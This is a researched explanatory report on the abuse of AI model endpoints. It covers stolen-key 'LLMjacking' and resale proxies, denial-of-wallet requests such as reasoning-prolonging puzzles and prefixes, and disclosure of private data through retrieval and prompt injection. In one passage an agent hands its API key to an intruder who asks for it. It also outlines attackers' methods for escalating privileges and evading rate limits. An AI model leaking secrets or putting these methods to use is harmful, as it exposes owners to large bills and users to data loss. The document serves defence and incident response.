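# Abuse of AI Model Endpoints and Disclosure of Sensitive Content in Model Responses

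## Model endpoints and the two kinds of incident

A model endpoint is the network address where software sends requests to an AI model and receives its responses. Many organisations that build products on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, rent a model that another company runs. They usually pay by the amount of text that passes through the endpoint.

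Two kinds of security incident happen at model endpoints. Endpoint abuse is unauthorized use of an endpoint that harms its owner. A thief may run a model on someone else's account, an attacker may send requests built to inflate a bill, or a rival may collect answers in bulk to copy the model. Disclosure happens when an answer contains protected information that its reader has no right to see. The information may come from the model's training data, a private document, the application's hidden instructions or another user's conversation. Disclosure does not require an attacker, since an honest question can cause it if the application's permissions are wrong.

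### The path of a request

Suppose a customer asks the assistant on an insurance company's website whether her policy covers a burst pipe. Her question goes first to the insurer's own server, which prepares it for the model.

The model has no information about this customer's policy, so the server searches an index of company documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the search runs with the customer's permissions, it can return only what she may read, but if it runs with the server's much wider permissions, it can return another customer's claim file.

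The server then assembles the context, which is everything the model receives for one response. The system prompt comes first and contains instructions from the insurer's developers, such as to answer only questions about insurance and never promise a payout. The conversation so far, the retrieved passages and the new question follow. Markers separate these parts, but the model processes all of them by the same mechanism. The model can therefore follow a sentence in a retrieved document as an instruction, which attackers exploit in prompt injection.

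The server sends the context with an API key, a secret string that identifies an account to the endpoint. The endpoint checks that the key is valid and that the account is within its limits. The key identifies the insurer and carries no information about the customer. Unless the insurer has added further restrictions, anyone who has a copy of the key can use the account from anywhere.

The provider's machines now split the text into tokens, units that are often only part of a word. The model processes the input tokens largely in parallel, then generates its answer one token at a time, computing each from everything before it. It stops when it generates an end marker or reaches a length limit, so nobody knows the answer's length in advance. Models that reason before they answer may also generate thousands of tokens that the customer never sees. If the assistant is an agent, a model that can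 call tools such as a claims database, the server runs each tool, adds the result to the context and sends it all back to the model, so one question can turn into dozens of requests.

The response returns to the insurer's server with a code for success and a count of the tokens used. The server may filter the text before the customer sees it. If they keep proper records, the insurer and the provider each write a log entry, and the provider adds the tokens to the account's bill. Providers commonly set separate prices for input and output, with output the dearer:

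charge = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Suppose the price is $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The insurer's system prompt takes 1,500 tokens, the retrieved passages 4,000, and the conversation with its latest question 500. The answer takes 400. The input costs 1.2 cents and the output 0.4 cents, for a total of 1.6 cents. The customer typed perhaps a dozen of the input tokens. If she had asked an equally short question that produced a 30,000-token answer, the insurer would have paid 31.2 cents, almost twenty times as much.

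### Who is involved, and what each can see

Three parties are involved. The model provider runs the model and the endpoint. The application operator, here the insurer, builds the product and holds the key. The user asks the questions. Sometimes a cloud platform between the provider and the operator hosts the models and issues the credentials, taking on much of the provider's role.

| Party | Can normally see | Cannot normally see |
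|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The account, the full context, the response, the token counts, patterns across many accounts | Who the user is; which documents that user may read |
| Application operator | Its users, its documents and their permissions, its own requests and responses, its bill | The training data; other customers' traffic |
| User | Her own question and the answer | The system prompt, most retrieved text, the bill |

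Contracts and privacy settings change the details, particularly how long a provider keeps the text, but the gaps in what each party can see matter more. If the assistant quotes a stranger's claim file to a customer, the provider has a record of an ordinary request and a fluent reply. The customer may notice, though she cannot easily tell a real file from an invented one. Only the insurer can compare the retrieved passage with the customer's permissions, and only if it logged the retrieval. Model copying is nearly the reverse, because a campaign spread over many accounts may show up only in the provider's records.

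The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, divides the work along similar lines in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). Providers are responsible for the robustness of the model, its built-in safeguards and the security of the machines that run it. "Consumers", meaning application developers and the organisations that deploy their work, are responsible for prompts and context, filtering within the application, compliance monitoring and incident detection. Incident detection is a heavy responsibility for consumers because they cannot see beyond their own accounts.

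Some of the people with the most to lose take no part in the request, such as the stranger whose claim file appeared in the answer or a person whose address is in the training data.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security practitioners usually classify harm by which of three properties it violates. Confidentiality means only people entitled to information can read it. Integrity means nobody improperly alters data or systems. Availability means the service works for its legitimate users when they need it.

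Disclosure is a loss of confidentiality more or less by definition. An attacker can also violate integrity to cause disclosure, for example by planting instructions in a document to tamper with what the model reads.

Endpoint abuse is harder to classify. Copying a model breaches the confidentiality of a valuable asset, though it need not expose anyone's personal data. Running models on stolen access starts with the loss of a secret key. It then uses part of the victim's quota, which reduces availability, and fills the account's records with requests the owner never made.

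Inflated bills are the hardest to classify. A denial-of-wallet attack harms the victim by running up its bill, and the service may work normally throughout. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists this conduct as Cost Harvesting. It places the technique in a group that "disrupt availability or compromise integrity", but the entry itself gives the attacker's aim as financial harm to the victim. One can stretch availability to cover the case, because a budget is a finite resource and an account that reaches its spending cap loses service. But an operator who monitors only whether the service is up will miss the attack.

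### Why nothing need look like a break-in

A conventional intrusion tends to leave signs, such as malformed input, a run of failed logins or an unfamiliar program on a server. Endpoint abuse and disclosure, however, can both consist entirely of well-formed requests, made with a valid key, and successful responses. *Input threats*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, also calls attacks of this sort "threats through use". MITRE describes adversaries who reach a model through "legitimate access to the inference API", meaning the endpoint.

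Capping the number of requests makes it harder to copy a model or flood a service. But a disclosure of sensitive content may take only one request, and MITRE warns that caps may not protect against attacks that need few. It also warns that a handful of very demanding queries may be harder to detect and block than a flood of simple ones.

The evidence therefore lies in things that a network filter does not check: who made the requests, how they fit together over time, what the response contained, and whether the reader was entitled to it. Investigators also cannot count on recreating this evidence later. A model generally does not produce the same output twice from the same input, as the Coalition for Secure AI points out, so a response that nobody saved may be permanently lost.

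Some incidents are easier to detect than this. The theft of the key may be an ordinary break-in elsewhere, and a clumsy attacker will hit limits and generate errors.

### Three ways of classifying the same events

Three published schemes classify different aspects of these events. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications ranks risks, ATLAS catalogues attackers' techniques, and the CoSAI framework lists types of incident. A single event can have a label in each.

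OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its LLM Top 10 on 3 August 2026, drawing on thousands of real incidents. Sensitive Information Disclosure ranks second and Unbounded Consumption sixth, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a reference page on the programming site Real Python. Their identifiers, LLM02:2026 and LLM06:2026, are taken from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* by Invicti, a security vendor. The ATLAS entries below come from release 2026.07, and the CoSAI types from version 1.0, dated 27 October 2025.

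| What happens | OWASP Top 10 | MITRE ATLAS | CoSAI framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone runs models on stolen access | No entry of its own | A case study, *LLM Jacking* | Unauthorized Access; API/Service Abuse |
| Requests inflate the victim's bill | Unbounded Consumption (LLM06) | Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) | API/Service Abuse |
| Someone copies the model from its answers | Unbounded Consumption, in the 2025 edition | Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024) | Model Theft/Extraction |
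| An answer repeats private training data | Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) | Exfiltration via AI Inference API; LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) | Model Inversion |
| An answer discloses a private document or another user's content | Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM Data Leakage | Data Leakage |
| An answer discloses the system prompt | Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08) | Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) | No type of its own |

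Some of these matches are loose. CoSAI's example of Data Leakage is hackers gaining access to medical records used in training, which need not involve a model's response. Its example of API/Service Abuse is someone overloading a translation service until it fails, and does not mention the bill.

The sharpest disagreement is over how to classify model extraction, the copying of a model through its API. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* lists it with denial of wallet and resource-intensive queries, presumably because all three involve excessive use. MITRE groups it with the theft of training data because both take secret information out through the endpoint. OWASP's grouping is more useful for setting usage limits, and MITRE's for working out what was lost. An organisation that counts incidents by category will get different totals depending on which grouping it uses.

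Stolen access to a model, or LLMjacking, fits no category well. MITRE separates Cost Harvesting, where the attacker wants to hurt the victim financially, from resource hijacking, where the attacker wants the computing power. A thief who runs up an enormous bill by using the model falls under resource hijacking. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Jacking*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS case record, breaks one such incident into seven steps and six techniques.

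This distinction also affects how to read MITRE's maturity grades. Cost Harvesting is graded "Feasible", which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reserves for techniques shown to work in a research or academic setting. LLM Data Leakage has the higher grade "Demonstrated", and Exfiltration via AI Inference API has the highest, "Realized". Bills from stolen access do not count as Cost Harvesting under MITRE's definition, so they cannot raise its grade. The "Feasible" grade therefore does not mean that nobody has yet suffered a ruinous bill through an endpoint.

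### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which protected information reaches someone who is not entitled to it, or someone uses an endpoint without authority and to its owner's loss. When the insurer's assistant shows the customer a stranger's claim file, that is an incident, even though she asked in good faith and nobody attacked anything.

A vulnerability is a weakness that would allow such an event. If a tester discovers that the insurer's document index ignores permissions, and the records show that no customer has ever received another's file, the insurer has a vulnerability to fix but no disclosure to report. If the records do not go back far enough to show this, the problem is harder because the insurer cannot use them to rule out a past disclosure.

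Violating the terms of service breaks a contract. For example, a customer who uses her own key and pays her own bill might use a model to write fake product reviews against the provider's rules. The provider can close her account, but she has not taken secrets from the endpoint or service from anyone else. The distinction is less clear with distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Where the provider's terms forbid it, collecting answers in bulk for that purpose both breaks the contract and copies the model.

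Accidental overspend is the easiest of these to confuse with an attack. Suppose a scheduling error makes the insurer's nightly job, which summarises new claims, run every minute over a weekend. The bill on Monday could match that of a denial-of-wallet attack, even though every request came from the insurer's own software. An attacker can also make the insurer's own software run up such a bill, by planting text in an agent's context that sends it into loops of needless, expensive tool calls. MITRE describe this under the heading Agentic Resource Consumption. The bill alone doesn't show which of the two happened, so the insurer has only a suspected incident until someone traces what started the requests.

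## Running models on stolen access

Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024 for a case that had most of the features of later ones. An intruder got into a web server through a known flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, then took Amazon cloud credentials and used them to look for a Claude model. TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers* describes a script among the intruder's tools that checked credentials for ten AI services. The script sent just enough to determine what each credential could do and what quotas it had, without running any substantive queries on the models.

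Sysdig estimated that such an intruder could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. Its September 2024 report, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for a thief using the most advanced models of the time. Both figures are potential costs, not actual bills. At first the thieves used models that the victim had already enabled, but by September they were trying to enable models themselves. Some also sold access to people whom AI providers had banned or to buyers in sanctioned countries.

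### Getting in

The simplest way to get access is to find API keys in public code. Developers put keys in their code so that their programs can use them, and sometimes they publish the code with the keys still in it. The security firm Entro Labs left working Amazon keys on public sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code. According to GBHackers (2025), strangers began probing the keys after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes in the fastest case.

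Other thieves take keys from developers' machines. SecurityBrief US reports that Google has found password-stealing malware that now also searches the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain keys in plain text. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes poisoned packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The packages steal keys from developers who install them, then infect whatever those developers release.

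Attackers can also steal a key from a customer who did nothing wrong. Those who breached Zeabur, a Taiwanese cloud platform, got the AI keys its users had stored there. The OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026) records unauthorized use of those keys and financial losses for their owners.

Thieves most often steal a cloud credential rather than an API key for a model, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026), written with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The report draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated during 2026 at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. The difference matters because an API key usually opens one service, while a cloud credential identifies a person or program to a whole cloud account and may let its holder create new keys.

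One group, which Google tracks as UNC6993, got into a cloud machine through a misconfigured service account key, a credential meant for software. The group also ran a fake portal for people who wanted to join a circle of LLM users. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that visitors pasted in data containing a live access token, a temporary pass unrelated to the tokens that models read. Because the token's owner had already logged in, the thieves needed neither a password nor the code from the owner's phone. UNC6993 then tried to create more keys and turn on more services, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges, according to Google, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

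Some thieves don't need a credential. Ollama is a program for running AI models on one's own computer, and some owners leave it open to the internet without a password. Le Café du Geek's *LLMjacking* reports that Google found scripts that search for these servers and install the thief's own models on them. The owner loses computing power and electricity, and there is no per-token charge to reveal the theft.

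Attackers can also gain access through routing software. Companies that use several models often send all their requests through one gateway, which holds the keys to every provider and issues its own, more limited keys to staff. In one of Google's cases, the attacker exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a popular gateway, to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials.

### Testing the access and widening it

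*Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) describes a group that collected keys from GitHub and checked which ones worked by requesting single-token answers, which kept the volume too low to set off an alert. At the earlier example price of $10 per million output tokens, each answer costs a thousandth of a cent. A thief could test thousands of keys for a few cents, which would be billed to the victims.

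A stolen credential that works may still lack permission to run the models the thief wants. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) includes a case from May 2026 in which an attacker got around this, which Shivam describes in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*. The attacker had a long-term access key to a company's cloud account and began by checking what the account was and what it could do. When the cloud service denied access to its AI models, the attacker obtained temporary credentials and raised the stolen identity's permissions to administrator level. The service still required customers to describe their intended use on a form before it would unlock the models, and SiliconANGLE reports that the attacker filled it in.

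The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or more than 1,600 a second, before the service throttled the account. Many seemed to come from the attacker's paying customers, since they varied in length and called several models in several regions. Some small requests only checked whether the service was still up. CrowdStrike does not give the final bill, and the number of requests is a poor guide to it because nobody has said how many the service answered before it started refusing them.

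CrowdStrike also reports that Cost Harvesting was the most common ATLAS "Impact" technique it saw in the year to June 2026. This seems inconsistent with MITRE's "Feasible" grade, but CrowdStrike may apply the Cost Harvesting label more loosely than MITRE does. Its report introduces the May case under both LLMjacking and cost harvesting, though the attacker was after money. If CrowdStrike is using the label more loosely, its ranking shows that large bills are common but is little evidence of malice.

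In several of Google's cases, the intruders turned on AI services that the victim had never used. A company with a cloud account can therefore receive an enormous bill for language models even if it uses none. Intruders also create their own accounts to keep access if the victim finds the original leak. One disguised such an account as an internal tool for reducing bills.

Another attacker got around rate limits by repeatedly creating service accounts and deleting them soon afterwards, which Google calls a "burn and rotate" strategy. Where a limit applies to each account, a new account gets its own allowance. The attacker also watched the victim's billing page to see how the charges were growing.

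Some intruders build their own infrastructure inside the victim's cloud. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes one who entered through a GitHub credential that a developer had accidentally exposed. The intruder turned on Google's enterprise AI service, set up a publicly reachable gateway, and asked the cloud provider to raise the victim's GPU quota. The intruder also ran a RAG system on the victim's own data, so the victim faced a loss of confidentiality as well as unauthorized charges.

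### The resale trade

To sell the tokens they can't use themselves, thieves need a proxy, a server that sits between the buyers and the AI provider. Google calls these services "LLM Mixers", and Unit 42 calls them "transfer stations".

A buyer pays the reseller and gets a key that works only on the reseller's proxy. When the buyer sends a request, the proxy attaches a stolen key from its pool and forwards the request to the provider, which sees only the victim's account. The proxy then passes back the answer and deducts the tokens used from the buyer's balance. If a victim cancels one key, the proxy can switch to another. Free, open-source software that also has legitimate uses does nearly all of this.

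Many of the buyers are ordinary developers who want cheap access or live where the providers do not sell. Unit 42 warns that resellers may secretly send requests to worse models than the ones advertised, and may read whatever passes through. Developers who use these resellers could therefore be exposing their employers' source code to criminals.

Jamie Collier of Google Threat Intelligence Group told journalists that his team saw only a handful of these incidents at the start of 2026, but that a real ecosystem was now emerging (Infor.pl, *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, 2026). In one investigation, Google found one group breaking into companies and another reselling the access. This is a large change from 2024, when Sysdig described one intruder with a script.

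Demand seems to have grown too, since the average price of an AI account more than doubled during 2026 on the underground forums that Google watches. Resellers still charge far less than the providers. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the Financial Times, gives discounts of up to 97%, which would reduce a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers also guarantee access and replace blocked accounts for free, which requires a large supply of spare accounts.

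### An unlimited plan for $60

Jet Night, one of the resellers in Google's report, offers an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while comparable legitimate plans cost $100 to $250. A thief supplying Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs. For comparison, CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* reports just over 85,000 requests on 11 July 2024, a day that stood out in Sysdig's data at the time.

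Dividing the bill by the calls gives a little under $2 per call:

$1,000,000 ÷ 500,000 calls = $2 per call

A cost of up to $2 per call is high, as much as 125 times the 1.6 cents for the insurance customer's question in the earlier example. At that example's prices, $2 buys a million tokens of input or 200,000 of output. Calls from coding agents can be very long, and the most capable models cost more than the example prices, but $2 is still best read as a ceiling because the loss of nearly $1 million may cover more than eight hours and more than the 500,000 calls. Google's general figure for its worst cases is over $100,000 in a single day, which would be oddly low if one victim lost nearly $1 million in eight hours.

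If the true cost were only a tenth as high, at 20 cents a call, a $60 monthly subscription would pay for 300 calls, compared with 30 at $2 a call. At dozens of calls per agent task, a busy programmer might use up even 300 in an afternoon. Jet Night would need the monthly fees of nearly 17,000 subscribers to buy a million dollars' worth of tokens legitimately.

An honest reseller could profit from light users. Someone who asked only questions like the insurance customer's could ask 3,750 a month before the reseller lost money. But a discounted unlimited plan attracts the heaviest users, and a reseller who pays full price for tokens cannot afford them. A reseller with stolen keys pays nothing for tokens, so after paying for servers and the keys themselves, they keep nearly all of the $60 as profit, however much the subscribers use.

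Google concludes from the price gap that Jet Night can make money only with stolen keys. The service's outages also suggest that it uses them. Jet Night has announced several outages on its Telegram channel, and Google thinks the likely cause is victims discovering the theft and cancelling their keys.

Google's figures come from cases it chose to report. As Duggan points out, Google gives no count of incidents or victims and no total loss, so nobody can calculate an average from them. Unit 42 also describes a theft that cost nearly $1 million, in which the thieves were using the stolen credentials in a transfer station within minutes. Neither company names its victim, so adding the two bills together could count the same one twice.

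### What decoy servers can show

Between December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar Security ran a honeypot, a decoy made to look like an unprotected AI system, and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days. Pillar traced some of them to a marketplace called silver.inc, which sold access at 40 to 60% below the normal price, and named the campaign Operation Bizarre Bazaar.

Legitimate users have no reason to connect to a decoy, so almost everyone who does is looking for open AI servers. Pillar recorded an average of 875 sessions a day, which is good evidence that people search for these servers constantly. The sessions are also a good record of what people try when they find one.

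Figures from the decoy are poor evidence of harm, because it had no customers and no real bill. Its session count also doesn't measure the number of attackers, since one script can open thousands of sessions. And a decoy that imitates an open server will miss thieves who use stolen cloud credentials to enter real companies' systems, which is how most of them get in, according to Google.

Not all of the 35,000 sessions belong to Bizarre Bazaar. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that by the end of January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate actor. That actor was probing servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data, apparently to get into companies' internal systems. Pillar links the remaining attackers to silver.inc based on timing and shared infrastructure. This inference is reasonable,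 but unrelated criminals sometimes rent the same servers.

### Two thefts from the victim's side

In March 2026 a thief stole an API key from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and used about $600,000 worth of model access over three weeks. METR (2026) published an unusually frank account of how this happened.

A METR researcher had built a web application for managing AI agents, leaving most of the coding to AI, and put it on a personal rented server behind a Google login. A fault in the application could turn off the login check without warning and let everyone in. METR suspects that the thief found the application by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The thief then asked an agent for its API key, and the agent disclosed it.

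Nobody noticed the $600,000 of extra use, in part because METR regularly runs large experiments and heavy traffic looked normal. METR also tests unreleased models, which produce so many spurious errors that staff had learned to ignore them. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone when the provider was refusing requests for exceeding the rate limit. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to reveal the extra use. At the time, METR also had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

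The other theft was obvious from the bill. In February 2026 somebody used a stolen key belonging to three developers in Mexico to run Google's Gemini models. The developers normally spent about $180 a month. They owed $82,314 for 48 hours, according to The Daily Perspective's *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026). The account comes from a Reddit post by one of the developers, as Maruccia notes in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*.

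The thief in Mexico spent about $41,000 a day, compared with an average of $29,000 at METR. METR's thief could go unnoticed among other usage, while the developers' bill in the Mexico case was more than 450 times its usual size. Any sensible anomaly detection would have flagged it within the hour, but a person or an automated system would still have had to stop the requests.

### Which controls break which step

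Google and Unit 42 both publish long lists of recommended controls. They are easier to judge when set against the steps of the theft.

| Step | Control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a key | Automatic scanning of code for secrets | A supplier that stores the key may leak it |
| Logging in as the victim | Multi-factor login that resists phishing | A thief with a live access token does not need to log in |
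| Using the credential later | Short-lived credentials | The thief may be quick, or may hold a long-term key that issues new ones |
| Turning on models, creating accounts | Least privilege, with AI services blocked by default | An identity that can change permissions can undo the block |
| Sending requests through a proxy | Rules on which networks may use the key | The thief may run the proxy inside the victim's own cloud |
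| Running up the bill | Hard spending caps and quotas for each model | An administrator's credential can raise the cap |

Least privilege means giving each credential only the permissions its job requires. In the CrowdStrike case, this control worked at first because the stolen identity had no access to the models, but it failed when the attacker was able to use that identity to gain administrator rights. Companies can also issue separate keys for separate models, so that someone who steals the key to a simple internal tool cannot use it to run the most expensive model.

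Short-lived credentials solve the problem of keys that sit in old code for years, because a credential that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it on GitHub the next day. They do much less against an organised reseller. If Jet Night's supplier really spent a million dollars in eight hours, a one-hour credential would still have allowed about $125,000 of spending at that rate. In the CrowdStrike case, the attacker used a long-term key to obtain temporary credentials, so a company gains little by adding short-lived credentials while the old keys still work.

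Spending caps are the last defence, and people easily confuse them with alerts. An alert sends a message when spending passes a set amount but lets requests continue, while a cap makes the endpoint refuse them. Suppose the Mexican developers had set an alert at $500, the thief had passed it at midnight, and they had read the message at eight in the morning. Their bill was growing by about $1,700 an hour on average, so they would have owed around $14,000 by then. A hard cap at $500 would have limited the loss to $500 plus whatever the thief spent before the provider's count caught up.

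Some companies avoid hard caps mainly because a cap also cuts off honest customers. A shop whose assistant hits its limit on the busiest day of the year loses sales. Unit 42 says many providers set no limit, to avoid interrupting work whose volume nobody can predict. A thief who uses up the cap also takes the service down for its owner, a point Sysdig made about quotas in 2024. A hard cap still makes sense for a small company, which can survive a day without its assistant more easily than an $82,000 bill. A hospital or a bank might reasonably choose a high cap with several alerts below it.

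Caps fail if the thief can change them. Unit 42 warns that thieves with a privileged developer's account can remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts and logging. Permission to raise the cap therefore has to belong to an identity that developers do not use day to day. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) lists caps and quotas for each model among Google's recommendations. METR has since added alerts to its keys "where possible", which suggests that alerts are still unavailable for some keys.

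### Who should pay

The provider bills the thief's requests like any others, and victims have very little recourse once charged, according to Unit 42. In the Mexican case, the developers asked Google for relief and said it had offered no adjustment.

The providers' argument rests on a division of duties that the cloud industry usually calls shared responsibility and Google calls "shared fate". At a briefing reported by Infor.pl, Collier said that the provider secures the data centres and the customer has to look after logins and credentials. On this view, the provider does not owe the customer for what a thief does with a stolen key. The provider also did the work, since its machines ran the thief's requests. Refunding every claim would give customers less reason to be careful and would attract false claims from people who had spent too much.

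Customers can reply that the provider's own decisions contributed to the problem. KPMG says a default setting in Google Cloud made the Mexican team's situation worse. The setting can give old keys, created for services such as Maps, permission to use Gemini. Website owners commonly put Maps keys in the code of their pages, where any visitor can read them. The risk was modest when the keys worked only for Maps. If a key later gains access to Gemini, a thief can use it to run up charges of thousands of dollars an hour, even though the customer has made no new mistake. The Daily Perspective reports that researchers at Truffle Security found 2,863 live Google keys exposed in public.

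Customers can also point out that the provider is better placed to stop the loss. It counts every token as the model produces it, and it could notice when an account that normally spends $180 a month starts spending that much every few minutes. According to Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*, some AI providers now detect this kind of abuse, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards to limit the damage.

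The providers' case is strongest against a customer who published a key, ignored the alerts and turned down a spending cap. It is much weaker if the provider widened what the key could do or offered no cap. METR was offered no cap, but it avoided the dispute because its credits were free and the developer bore the cost of the computing. Zeabur's customers could blame a third party, and Zeabur's founder has promised them compensation.

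## Requests built to cost more than they should

A cost-amplification attack is a request built to cause far more computation than its size suggests. An attacker who only wants to run up a bill may need only an ordinary chatbot account, or control of a document that somebody's AI agent will read, rather than a stolen key like those in the previous section. Many of these attacks aim at denial of wallet, a term that *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces to 2021 research on pay-as-you-go cloud services. The wider idea of attacking a model through its running costs began with sponge examples, inputs that Shumailov and colleagues designed in 2021 to make neural networks use more energy and time.

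### The cost of a request and who pays it

As before, a request costs its input tokens times the input price, plus its output tokens, hidden reasoning included, times the output price. The amplification ratio compares the two counts:

amplification ratio = output tokens ÷ input tokens

Suppose someone types a 60-token puzzle and the model generates 17,000 tokens in reply, about 283 times as many. At the earlier example prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the input costs about a hundredth of a cent and the output costs 17 cents.

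If the same person types the puzzle into the insurer's assistant, where the system prompt and retrieved passages add 5,500 tokens, the ratio falls to about 3, but the cost rises slightly, to 18 cents. The ratio is therefore only a rough measure of the attacker's leverage and a poor measure of the victim's loss.

These attacks depend on someone other than the attacker paying for the work, because nobody gains by inflating their own bill. On a free or flat-fee service, the provider bears the cost. At 17 cents a request, a $20 monthly subscription would cover fewer than 120 of these puzzles, although the provider's real cost is presumably lower than its list price. The insurer is in a similar position because it pays by the token for an assistant that its customers use for free.

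A customer who pays by the token can also be a victim if someone else's text gets into the context and makes the model do extra work. The text might arrive through indirect prompt injection in a web page or code repository, or in the output of a tool that an agent calls. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao et al., 2026) adds that a dishonest proxy between the customer and the provider could insert it. The resellers in the previous section run such proxies.

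### Very long answers

An attacker who wants a long answer has to delay the token that ends it. Earlier attacks tried to lower that token's probability at every step, or to make the model repeat a phrase dozens of times. Both are hard to do reliably, because the model picks each token partly at random and one unexpected token can return the model to a normal answer.

Miao and colleagues instead target the beginning of the answer. They search for a 20-token prefix that makes the model open with a short phrase expressing doubt when placed before an ordinary question. A reasoning model that starts this way tends to keep rechecking its work. The search also favours prefixes that keep the model's later steps focused on the opening phrase and keep its predictions uncertain, since uncertainty normally falls as a model approaches its answer.

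They consider one attacker who has the model's parameters, as anyone does with an open model, and another who can only send it a limited number of queries. The table gives average answer lengths, in tokens, for grade-school maths problems. The baseline is the same questions without the prefix. For comparison, the table also includes a simple prompt that asks for an exhaustively detailed answer.

| Model | Ordinary question | Simple prompt for detail | Chatter Attack | Increase from the attack |
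|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7b | 424 | 884 | 13,346 | 31.5× |
| QwQ-32b | 991 | 2,634 | 3,298 | 3.3× |
| gpt-oss-20b | 253 | 1,055 | 1,980 | 7.8× |

The 31.5× figure is an increase in answer length, not an amplification ratio, and it comes from the smallest of the three models. The experiment capped every answer at 16,384 tokens, so the largest possible increase for that model was about 39×. On QwQ-32b, the sophisticated attack did only a little better than asking for a lot of detail. The best result for an attacker who can only send queries was 18.5×, also on the smallest model.

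The increase is smaller for harder questions because their ordinary answers are already long. On coding problems, the smallest model's answers grew 3.7×, from 1,555 tokens to 5,788.

Miao and colleagues also tried instructions telling the model to reason briefly. The most effective one cut the token count from 13,346 to 5,088, still 12 times the normal length. It also reduced accuracy under attack from 70% to 35%. Without the attack, the model got 99% right.

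### Very long reasoning

A filter can catch a prefix found by automated search if it looks like gibberish, but a hard puzzle in plain English looks like something a customer might ask. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a model to write short puzzles that make other models reason for as long as possible. Their attacker has one or more ordinary flat-fee subscriptions and no access to the target's parameters. The attacker develops the puzzles on open models and then sends them to the commercial one.

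The obvious way to train the puzzle-writer is to try each puzzle on a model and reward the ones that produce the most reasoning, but this gets slower as the puzzles get better. When Liu and colleagues timed seven puzzles of increasing strength, the answers took from 23 to 191 seconds each. They therefore trained a small predictor to estimate the length of the reasoning from a model's internal state just after it reads the puzzle. Each estimate takes about 0.2 milliseconds. Given two new puzzles, the predictor picks the one that causes longer reasoning about 71% of the time, which was accurate enough for training.

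ThinkTrap, an attack by Li and colleagues, uses the slower method of refining its prompts with the target's actual responses. According to Zhang and colleagues, it drew long outputs from commercial services and, in a separate test, slowed a server in a controlled deployment. The first result shows that an outsider can find prompts that produce long outputs without a copy of the model. The server test is weaker evidence about large commercial services, which have many more machines and their own defences.

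Liu and colleagues tested ReasoningBomb on seven open models and three commercial ones released in 2025: Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Their shortest puzzles averaged 60 tokens and produced 17,096 tokens of output, an amplification ratio of 287. Puzzles averaging 181 tokens produced slightly more output (18,759 tokens), but their ratio was only 104.

The size of the increase depends on the baseline. The 181-token puzzles produced 16 times as much output as simple factual questions, which averaged 1,158 tokens, but only 1.6 times as much as problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The AIME problems produced 11,926 tokens with no attacker involved, an output-to-input ratio of 97. The gap was wider on some commercial models. Claude 4.5, for example, averaged 9,591 tokens for an AIME problem and 24,701 for a puzzle.

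AutoDoS, an older attack, shows why the ratio can be misleading. Its prompts average 5,215 tokens, and its ratio across the ten models was only 2.2. But on Claude 4.5 it produced 32,285 tokens, more than any version of ReasoningBomb. At the example prices, that request would cost 33 cents, compared with 25 cents for the 181-token puzzle.

The puzzles are hard to detect. On one open model, Liu and colleagues tested a filter that checked each prompt for unnatural text and signs of an attempt to cause excessive reasoning. They also had a second model read the first 2,000 tokens of each answer. The prompt filter caught every AutoDoS prompt, but the two checks together flagged only 1.6% of the puzzles. They also flagged 1.1% of the AIME problems, so they can barely distinguish the puzzles from legitimate math problems. A provider may do better by looking at the account's activity, since few honest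 users send only long puzzles.

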